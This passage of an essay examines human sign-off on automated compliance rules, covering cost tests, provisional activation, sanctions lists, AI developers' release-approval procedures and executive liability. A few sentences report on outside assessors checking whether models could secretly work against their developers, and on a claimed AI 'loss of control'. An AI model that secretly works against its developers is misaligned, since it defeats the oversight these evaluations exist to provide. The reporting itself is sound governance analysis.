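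She also needs test cases with expected outcomes. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, describe a method in which the coder decides how a scenario should turn out, runs it through the rules, and investigates if the program disagrees. If the same person writes the rule and the scenarios, however, a misunderstanding can end up in both. They give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may think it obvious that the ban doesn't concern someone who can't run, and so never write that down. It would be safer for somebody else to write the scenarios from the statute. Under Ortega's reading of SB 53, they might include these:

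| Scenario | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Alert on 1 March, confirmed as an incident on 12 March | Report due 16 March |
| Outsider notices the incident on 1 March, no alert | Incident lead enters 1 March, report due 16 March |
| Developer discovers an imminent danger to life at noon on 5 March | Disclosure to an appropriate authority by noon on 6 March |
| Thief takes model weights, causing only property damage | No report due for the theft |
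| A catastrophic risk materialises, seriously injuring 60 people and killing none | Report due |

The condition in each row would catch a mistake that a competent programmer could make. Of the five conditions, test cases have the most direct support, since they exposed all three hidden errors in the Wolfram Language work. But that work covered only four statements and didn't compare testing with careful reading. Witt and colleagues ran only preliminary tests, and the Georgetown researchers had no test cases written by policy experts.

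No one knows how much time a reviewer needs. Cigna's 1.2 seconds is too little, and Witt and colleagues gave trained people most of a working day to write rules for three or four sections. Reading a rule should take less time than writing one, though perhaps not much less if the reviewer has to interpret the statute herself. A company that tests its reviewers with planted mistakes could also measure how many they find when given five, 20 or 60 minutes.

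The evidence on expertise is better but indirect. The meta-analysis found gains where people were better than the AI, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may explain it. Witt and colleagues recommend that a team have expertise in the area of law, in interpreting statutes and in programming. Ortega may well lack the programming expertise, which an engineer could supply. Written guidance on recurring questions, such as always coding "shall" as an obligation, might also make reviewers more consistent. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, agreement on one set of rules rose from 78% to 95% after the researchers added guidance for difficult cases, but the labellers were language models.

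Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to test, because a volunteer in an experiment can't lose her job for disagreeing. Most of the evidence for it comes from reports like STAT's. A company can at least check what happened to the last few rules an approver refused. If the engineers fixed them, she probably has the power she needs, but she doesn't if a manager found someone else to sign.

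## Which rules can wait for a signature?

Even an approver with time, expertise and the power to refuse needs a while to read a rule, and the rule stays off until she finishes. If Maria Ortega takes two days to review the rule for the SB 53 deadline, a colleague can count the 15 days by hand in the meantime. But payments to a terrorist group will go through during the two days she spends reviewing a rule that stops them.

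### A cost test

A company can estimate roughly which rules should wait. Approval before activation pays when

```
p × d × L  >  W × H + R
```

where

- p is the chance that the rule is wrong,
- d is the share of errors that review catches,
- L is the loss from an uncaught error,
- W is the number of days the rule waits,
- H is the daily loss without the rule,
- R is the cost of the review.

The left side is the loss the company can expect the review to prevent, and the right side is the cost of getting that review. Suppose p is 6%, about the share of SAGE's approved rules that experts objected to. The other figures are illustrative: d is 50%, L is $200,000, W is two days, H is $500 and R is $400.

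```
benefit:  0.06 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $6,000
cost:     2 × $500 + $400       = $1,400
```

This rule should wait for approval. But if each day without it cost $50,000, the cost of waiting would rise to $100,400, and the rule should go live at once because even a reviewer who caught every error would save only $12,000. If she caught the original 50% of errors, she would have to finish in under three hours for the wait to be worthwhile.

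The answer also depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. With H back at $500:

| Errors that review catches | Expected benefit | Cost | Should the rule wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6,000 | $1,400 | Yes |
| 12% | $1,440 | $1,400 | Only just |
| 1% | $120 | $1,400 | No |

At 1%, the benefit doesn't cover the $400 for the reviewer's time, so the review would be a waste of money as a check on accuracy, however quickly she did it. There is no published figure for d, so a company would have to measure it by testing its own reviewers with planted mistakes.

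The other numbers are guesses too, and the people who supply them have reasons to skew them. An engineer who wants a release will tend to exaggerate H, while a lawyer who expects the blame will exaggerate L. It would be safer to settle the figures for each kind of rule before anyone has a deadline to meet. L should also include harm to patients, customers and the public, or the company will rush out rules whose mistakes harm other people. If a single bad rule could ruin the company, it should be more cautious than a formula based on averages implies.

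Under the test, approval matters only as a way to catch errors, but Ortega's signature is also evidence of how the company interprets "discovering". For that purpose, she has to sign before the first incident, but not necessarily before activation.

### Sanctions lists

Some legal duties leave almost no time for approval. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze, or "block". According to OFAC's *Financial Intelligence*, blocking "immediately imposes an across-the-board prohibition" on transfers and other dealings with that property. If a bank takes two days to approve a change to its software, the prohibition still applies during those two days.

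Other sanctions measures can also take effect on the day they are published. *Latest Research System Updates*, a private log of Treasury actions, has a 1 October 2026 entry for a determination about Iran's automotive and rail sectors that took effect that day. Not having read the list is also unlikely to be an excuse. The *OFAC SDN List Data Specification Notice*, a guide to the list's data, discusses the list's effective dates in terms of "actual and constructive notice". Constructive notice means that the law treats someone as knowing something even if they don't.

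The bank can still have a named approver if she signs off before new names are published. Ortega's counterpart there could sign a rule that freezes the property of everyone on the list as soon as OFAC publishes it, and decide how closely a customer's name must match. New names would then load without her approval. She would give up little judgement, because OFAC has already decided who belongs on the list.

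This works less well for people the list leaves out. *OFAC FAQ 91*, last amended in August 2024, warns that some sanctions block whole categories of people whether or not their names appear, such as anyone who meets the definition of the "Government of Venezuela" in a 2019 presidential order. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also blocks any entity in which blocked persons together own at least half, directly or indirectly. If one listed person owns 30% of a shipping company and another owns 25%, the bank must block the company's property, even though a search for its name may find nothing. Somebody has to research the ownership or interpret the definition, and the prohibition applies while they do it.

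### Activating first and approving soon after

The company can use *provisional activation* for a rule that is urgent but needs judgement. The rule goes live once it passes the automated checks, and a named person must approve or reject it by a deadline. The software marks the rule as provisional and logs every case it affects. If the approver rejects the rule, staff use the log to find and correct those cases.

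The cost test needs a small change to compare this with waiting. The same person does the same review either way, so d and R cancel out. What remains is the cost of having no rule for W days against the damage that a wrong rule could do in those days, K:

```
activate first when  W × H  >  p × K
```

In the first example, waiting costs $1,000, so activating the rule before sign-off pays only if a wrong rule would do less than about $16,700 of damage in the two days. In the second, waiting costs $100,000, so activating it first pays even if a wrong rule does the full $200,000 of damage before anyone reads it.

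The cost test rules out waiting for approval of the urgent rule, but the rule is still worth reviewing after it takes effect. Suppose a mistake would cost $20,000 in the first two days and $180,000 later. A $400 review that catches half of all mistakes would prevent an expected $5,400 of the later loss.

Many companies deploy AI before their governance is ready. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports on an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. When AI deployment outpaced governance, 56% said they continued within agreed risk limits, and about a third delayed deployment until their governance was ready. The question covered AI deployment in general, so we can't tell from it how many companies activate legal rules before approving them, or whether they ever approve them later.

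An approver may find it harder to reject a rule that has been running for two days than a draft, because rejecting it means reopening cases and admitting a mistake. Without a firm deadline, she may also never review it. The FDA's commissioner took almost three years to ratify the e-cigarette rule. If engineers activate ten provisional rules a day and she can review six, 80 will be waiting after 20 working days. The company should limit how many provisional rules can be live at once and, when it reaches the limit, activate no more except those required by a law that already binds it.

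### New restrictions and new permissions

The damage in the first few days depends partly on whether the rule stops people from doing something or lets them do it. Suppose a hospital's new rule wrongly allows billing clerks to open every health record. If the approver rejects it two days later, she can close the records again, but the clerks will still know what they read. The patients probably won't complain, because they don't know that anyone looked.

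If a new rule wrongly locks out a doctor on the night shift, the doctor will call the help desk within minutes. Staff can then lift the restriction, and usually little is lost. So it often makes sense to activate restrictions provisionally but hold permissions until someone signs off on them.

But restrictions aren't always the safe choice. The patient may need treatment during those minutes. A wrong restriction can also be unlawful. If a bank freezes the account of someone who only shares a name with a listed person, no sanctions duty requires the freeze, and the bank may be breaking its contract with the customer. OFAC publishes steps for checking whether a match is valid, starting with identifying which list the name is on. A bank should have someone ready to follow them as soon as the software stops a payment.

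Broad categories make it easier to block the wrong customers. *OFAC FAQ 91* notes that US sanctions prohibit most transactions with Cuban nationals, wherever they are. A programmer might turn that into a rule that blocks every customer born in Cuba. The rule would block American citizens who left Cuba as children, and refusing them because of their birthplace could break discrimination law.

One update can also contain both kinds of change. One OFAC notice announced new terrorism and Iran-related designations together with removals from its narcotics sanctions. Software that loads the whole file freezes some accounts and releases others at the same time. The bank could instead load the additions immediately and have someone confirm the removals that day, in case a faulty file has deleted names by accident. The confirmation shouldn't take much longer than that, because a person OFAC has removed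 may now have a right to their money.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody approves a rule in time. A permission can stay off, but switching off a restriction that the law requires would put the company in breach. For example, suspending a reporting rule after the law changes can have this result.

| New rule | While it awaits approval | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks may open health records | Off | Stays off |
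| Freeze property of newly listed people | On, under the approval given in advance | No further approval needed |
| Freeze property of people who seem to fit a blocked category | On, with a person checking each match | Stays on, and a more senior lawyer must decide |
| Release property of people removed from the list | Off until someone confirms the removal that day | A more senior lawyer must decide |
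| Calculate the SB 53 deadline | Off, with a lawyer counting the days | Stays off, and the lawyer keeps counting |

### Canada's approval levels

Canada's federal government has used a simpler test, in which systems that could do more harm need a higher level of approval. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports official decisions about people and businesses, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Before using a system, a department must complete an impact assessment that assigns the system to one of four levels. The requirements below come from the version in force before June 2025.

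| Level | Expected impact | Typical effects | Can software make the final decision? | Who must approve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Yes | Nobody |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Yes | Nobody |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | No | The deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | No | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

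Review and approval are separate under the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to examine systems at Level II and above, so a Level II system needed a review but no approval to operate.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the level through a questionnaire. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. Departments that score at least 80% on the second set get 15% off their risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. The discount lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where the deputy head did not have to approve systems. The discount may be a fair reward for good safeguards, but it depends on the department's own answers.

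The tool's instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, a department that knows less about its system can get a lower risk score and need approval from someone less senior. A company that copies the Canadian levels should give unknown risks the highest score instead.

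The questionnaire roughly measures L, the harm a system could do, including how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The approval levels ignore H, the harm caused by delay, so a very harmful system needs the ministers' approval even if every day without it also does serious harm. Leaving H out is defensible because the department that wants the system usually estimates H itself. But the approach would fail for sanctions, because a freeze has a high impact and the duty to impose it applies at once.

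Canada also approves systems, not individual rules. Changing a rule can still trigger another review, because departments must update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after significant modifications.

According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official would have to approve each impact assessment, and a summary of how the system is fair and effective, before the system went into use. The assessment tool's page, updated in May 2026, says that departments must review, approve and update their assessments. Someone may therefore have to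 approve a low-impact system's paperwork even where nobody has to approve the system itself.

### When people go around the approver

The cost test assumes that the rule stays inactive until someone approves it. If approval takes too long, people may activate the rule without it, and the company will have paid for a review that doesn't happen.

The most direct evidence comes from a survey that the accounting firm EY (2026) published in September. EY sells audits and advice on AI governance, so it benefits when companies worry about theirs. According to Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Forty-seven per cent said their company had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline, even though 98% had a formal AI policy.

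Even a perfectly random sample of 202 respondents would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. It is also unclear whom the 47% describes. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, applies it to AI decision-makers in general, whereas Neely seems to apply it to the 91% whose companies are testing or using AI agents. In both cases, the figure includes any company that has skipped a review at least once, whether it did so once in five years or does so every week.

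An earlier poll suggests that the practice is common in technology companies. In February 2026, 500 US business leaders in the industry told EY that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight (*autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind*, 2026). Some of those projects may never have needed approval, so the figure doesn't measure how many people evaded it.

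The surveys don't compare companies with fast and slow approval, so they don't prove that slow approval causes the bypassing. Managers do complain about the speed, though. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports that 77 of 100 British AI leaders in an IBM survey saw risk, governance and compliance processes as a drag. In a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, but 91% also thought their company's way of approving and monitoring AI needed to be more effective, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

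EY's survey also shows that 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions. These results don't give a value for d, since a review can find one problem and miss nine, but they suggest that the reviews people skip to save time would often have mattered.

A company can make sign-off harder to bypass by having the tracker load only signed or provisional rules. Engineers also have less reason to bypass it if they can activate an urgent rule provisionally and get an answer from Ortega within two days. The company should record how long she takes, because engineers will start looking for ways around her again if her answers take two weeks.

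## Who signs at AI developers, and who answers for a false statement?

Maria Ortega's real counterparts work at AI developers like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have published procedures for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. That decision matters far more than when a deadline starts, so one might expect a named person to make it.

### How three developers approve a model

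Anthropic comes closest. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result. The procedure doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree.

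The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. Requiring extra signatures here is sensible because executives in a commercial race will find that argument tempting.

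Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they like. They can choose who receives the report, but a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so there is a fair chance that someone who knows a statement in it is false will read it. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic (2026)). A separate yearly review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so the company would pass if the chief executive and the officer approved a badly reasoned Risk Report on time and told the board.

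Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can support a release or ask for more testing or stronger protections. A board committee on safety and security oversees these decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that this committee would have authority to halt a release.

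OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. It commits the company to recording why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Ortega's review triggers serve the same purpose for a rule. The part on safety incidents describes how staff analyse whether they have to report one, but doesn't identify who makes the final decision. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, according to the announcement (OpenAI (2026)).

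Google DeepMind is the vaguest of the three about who signs. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Some risky internal uses need the same decision. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) identifies the approver of model releases as a Launch Review forum, not a named person. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" and external accountability limited.

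| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, through reports. The board and Trust must approve marginal-risk cases |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI Leadership | A board committee, which can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Staff who assess the remaining risk | A "governance function" and the Launch Review forum | Reviewers, through escalation procedures that the framework doesn't describe |

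None of these release procedures requires a person to approve individual compliance rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the nearest duty, which is to make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". But that duty concerns the company's own policy, and Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

### Changes after the summer of 2026

OpenAI has changed its procedures most since the Hugging Face attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI put a model in the framework's top category for hacking ability for the first time. The existing framework requires adequate safeguards while such a model is being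 developed, even if the company never releases it.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The eventual aim is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would set this out.

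By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and required a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. "May" is weaker than one would expect for a group whose job is to advise on safeguards, but the wording may just be loose, since the post covers early research decisions as well as releases. OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So the process can lead to a refusal, which is better evidence that it works than a chart of committees, though OpenAI made that decision while the public and the authorities were watching closely.

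The people who supply the evidence for a sign-off also matter. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leads for the main areas of risk report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both accounts could describe much the same arrangement.

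In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

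This is a clever use of attestation, because the public also learns something from a decision not to sign. But it gives OpenAI a say over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, which was to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the same access as employees.

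California sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim yet. The defendant is the company, regardless of who inside OpenAI approved the relevant decisions.

### Meta's certifications and automated reviews

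The US government has held one technology company's chief executive personally accountable. In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, now Meta, for violating an earlier privacy order. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

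The new order requires Mark Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers each to certify every quarter that Meta's privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. The FTC warned that anyone who makes a false certification could personally face civil and criminal penalties. Meta must also have a privacy committee on its board and undergo regular outside assessments.

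The settlement was strict about what Zuckerberg and other executives would sign in future, but two of the five commissioners voted against it. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it gave the executives immunity for their part in the earlier violations.

Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it, and document its decisions. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had done so. Previously, human assessors had to approve a product before it could launch.

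Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still assess "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to describe as low-risk.

The new process could still involve plenty of human judgement. If Meta's lawyers decided in advance what every product that collects location data must do, software could apply their decision to each new product, much as Intuit's software does with each data request. But if a team described its product wrongly, perhaps because it didn't recognise a privacy problem, the software would apply the lawyers' decision to that inaccurate description, whereas a human assessor might have asked another question.

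Audits would find some of these mistakes. Suppose software makes 900 decisions a month and 2% are wrong. An auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 36% chance of finding no errors at all:

```
0.98^50 ≈ 0.36
```

Zuckerberg could then certify the programme in good faith based on a clean audit, even with about 18 faulty decisions in effect. FTC orders of this period commonly let the certifier rely on experts. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to prove that a false certification was deliberate.

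In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in the organisation that reviewed these risks, according to The New York Times. Michel Protti, who ran the privacy programme, told staff that moving from manual reviews to a more automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. Meta published no comparison that would let outsiders check this.

The FTC had already tried to go further than certification by requiring outside sign-off before product launches. In May 2023, it accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, citing gaps that the outside assessor had found. It proposed to stop Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material weaknesses. Meta called this a political stunt and challenged it in court. Executives had been certifying compliance during part of the period the FTC complained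 about, but the agency didn't seek penalties against them personally.

Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors in Delaware, alleging that the board had failed to make the company obey the original order and had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing and settled on the second day of the trial in July 2025, for an amount that later turned out to be $190 million. We can learn little about the certifications from this case, because the main events happened before Zuckerberg had to sign any.

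### What American AI and privacy laws make people sign

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, doesn't require an executive to certify anything personally. A large developer's published framework must explain, among other things, how the company uses outside assessors and how its internal governance ensures that people follow the framework. The law doesn't require an independent audit. A company that makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks, or fails to follow its own framework, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

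At the revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the percentage falls as revenue grows. A single penalty would do little to deter a developer that expects to earn $20 million by launching a month early, though the damage to its reputation from a lawsuit can be far greater than the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they had occurred. If a developer fails to file a report or makes a false statement, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The developer pays these penalties, as it does under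 SB 53.

California's privacy regulations come much closer to requiring a named approver. They took effect in January 2026 and require many businesses to assess the risks before they use personal data in certain ways, such as selling it or letting software make significant decisions about people. The assessment must record the names and positions of the people who reviewed or approved it, except lawyers who gave legal advice. At least one of the reviewers or approvers must have the authority to help decide whether the activity goes ahead. If the activity changes materially, the business has 45 days to update the assessment.

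The business must then send the state's privacy agency a summary of its assessments, with a declaration by a member of senior management who is directly responsible for them and knows enough to provide accurate information. That person declares under penalty of perjury that the business carried out the assessments and that the information is true. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that were already under way, and the first submissions aren't due until 1 April 2028, so nobody knows yet how executives will behave.

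To prove perjury in California, prosecutors generally have to show that a person knowingly stated something false. But if a person states something without qualification and doesn't know it to be true, the state's penal code treats that as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An executive who never looks at the assessments may therefore be taking a bigger risk than one who reads them carefully and misses an error.

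The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds outside assessments but no legal penalties. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI links its four assessors to it.

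| Law or agreement | In force? | Who signs or audits | Who pays for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The company publishes a framework, with no personal certification or mandatory audit | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The company publishes its protocols and reports incidents | The company, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
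| California privacy regulations | Since January 2026, with first submissions due in April 2028 | Named people approve each assessment, and an executive declares that the summary is true | The executive, if it amounts to perjury, and the business |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Executives signed for their companies, which accept outside assessments | Nobody, under the accord itself |

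A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells customers that it follows the accord and doesn't, the FTC could treat that as deception. It has pursued many companies over false privacy promises on the same grounds.

### Personal responsibility in British banking

Britain has more experience than the United States of assigning responsibility in advance. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators must approve people before they take certain senior jobs. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

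The regulator has to prove that a manager didn't take reasonable steps, so a manager isn't guilty just because something went wrong under them. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

The case most like Ortega's involves a failed computer system. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform that didn't work properly, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022 and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. The supplier responsible for running the platform had given assurances that it was ready, and the regulator found that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank could rely on the supplier.

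Like the lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, Abarca accepted other people's word on something he was responsible for checking. The bank paid nearly 600 times as much as he did, so regulators didn't penalize him in place of the company.

In a second case, Barclays made a false statement to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. The bank's 2019 letter said that its chief executive, Jes Staley, didn't have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bank's chairman sent the letter, but Staley had approved the wording and was the one who knew the facts. The FCA banned Staley from senior roles in finance and fined him £1.8 million. In 2025, a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

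The FCA would have identified the wrong person if it had looked only at who signed the letter. A company can make this mistake less likely by recording who supplied each fact as well as who signed.

It is harder to tell whether the regime prevents misconduct. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to please their regulator. The authorities have fined very few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that managers have become careful or that cases are hard to prove. The regime is probably most useful before any case begins, when a manager reads a list of responsibilities and finds one that nobody has been handling.

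### The case against SolarWinds and its security chief

American regulators tried to hold the security chief of SolarWinds responsible without such a list. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, and about 18,000 customers received it. The company disclosed the attack in December 2020.

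In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, who had become the company's chief information security officer. The lawsuit focused partly on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which claimed good practices on passwords, access controls and software development. The SEC alleged that Brown knew of serious weaknesses while he promoted the statement. In an internal presentation, he had written that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". According to the complaint, he had also signed sub-certifications about security controls, and executives relied on these when they reported to investors.

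The SEC didn't sue the chief executive, so Brown, the security chief, was the only individual defendant in a case about the whole company's security. This alarmed others in his profession. Many argued that the lawsuit would punish people for writing frank warnings, because the SEC had used Brown's own warnings as evidence against him.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the SEC's claim that weak cybersecurity violated a law about internal accounting controls, because he thought the law concerned financial accounting. He also dismissed the claims about how the company described the attack afterwards. But he let the fraud claims over the Security Statement continue against both SolarWinds and Brown, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was misleading in ways that mattered to investors.

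On 20 November 2025, the SEC permanently dropped its remaining claims before trial, without a settlement payment. It said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Brown had been a defendant for two years, and no court had decided whether he had lied.

The July 2024 ruling remains useful because the judge was willing to let a security chief face trial over an allegedly false claim about what the company did, but not over every weakness in its defences. Under the same approach, Ortega would face more legal risk for falsely stating that she had compared a rule with the statute than for choosing a reading that a court later rejected.

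### Who should pay when the statement is false?

A big advantage of penalizing companies is that they can decide how best to avoid the penalties. A developer that faces fines under SB 53 for late reports can spend money on monitoring, hire another lawyer or slow its releases. Ortega can do none of these alone. A company also pays regardless of who made the mistake, so it can't escape by blaming one employee.

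But shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine, often years after the executives who caused it have left. A chief executive whose bonus depends on launching a model this quarter may gain from a decision that costs the company more later. Personal penalties can change that incentive if the executive pays them out of their own money. The FCA forbids firms from paying fines that it imposes on their employees.

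Personal liability makes most sense for statements about things the signer knows or could easily check, such as whether Ortega read the statute. An executive can't know or easily check whether a model will ever deceive its developer. If executives faced prison for being wrong about it, they would either refuse to release anything or, as seems more likely, sign a statement too vague to be false. The company's lawyers would replace "the monitoring covers every model" with the less informative "the company maintains appropriate monitoring".

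Fear can also suppress the information that signatures are supposed to bring out. An engineer who sees a colleague's email quoted in a lawsuit may phone next time instead of writing. A regulator could limit this by treating an honest written warning as evidence in the writer's favour and asking what its recipients did next. In Brown's case, that would have meant paying more attention to the executives above him.

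Penalties should also depend on how much control the signer has. Otherwise the signer becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a say over releases and resources for the policy, so it would be reasonable to expect a lot from that person. A compliance manager at Meta who certifies a product based on a questionnaire someone else filled in has much less control. Punishing the manager would be easy but would not change the questionnaire.

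For a rule like Ortega's, the two kinds of liability can cover different failures. If the rule makes the company miss a deadline, the company pays the state, even if everyone acted carefully. If Ortega signed "I have compared this rule with the sections listed above" without opening them, she should face discipline from her employer and perhaps her professional body. If an engineer told her that the alerts covered every model, knowing that they didn't, the engineer should answer for that. If she gave an honest reason for starting the clock at the first alert and a judge prefers another date, the company should change the rule but not penalize her.
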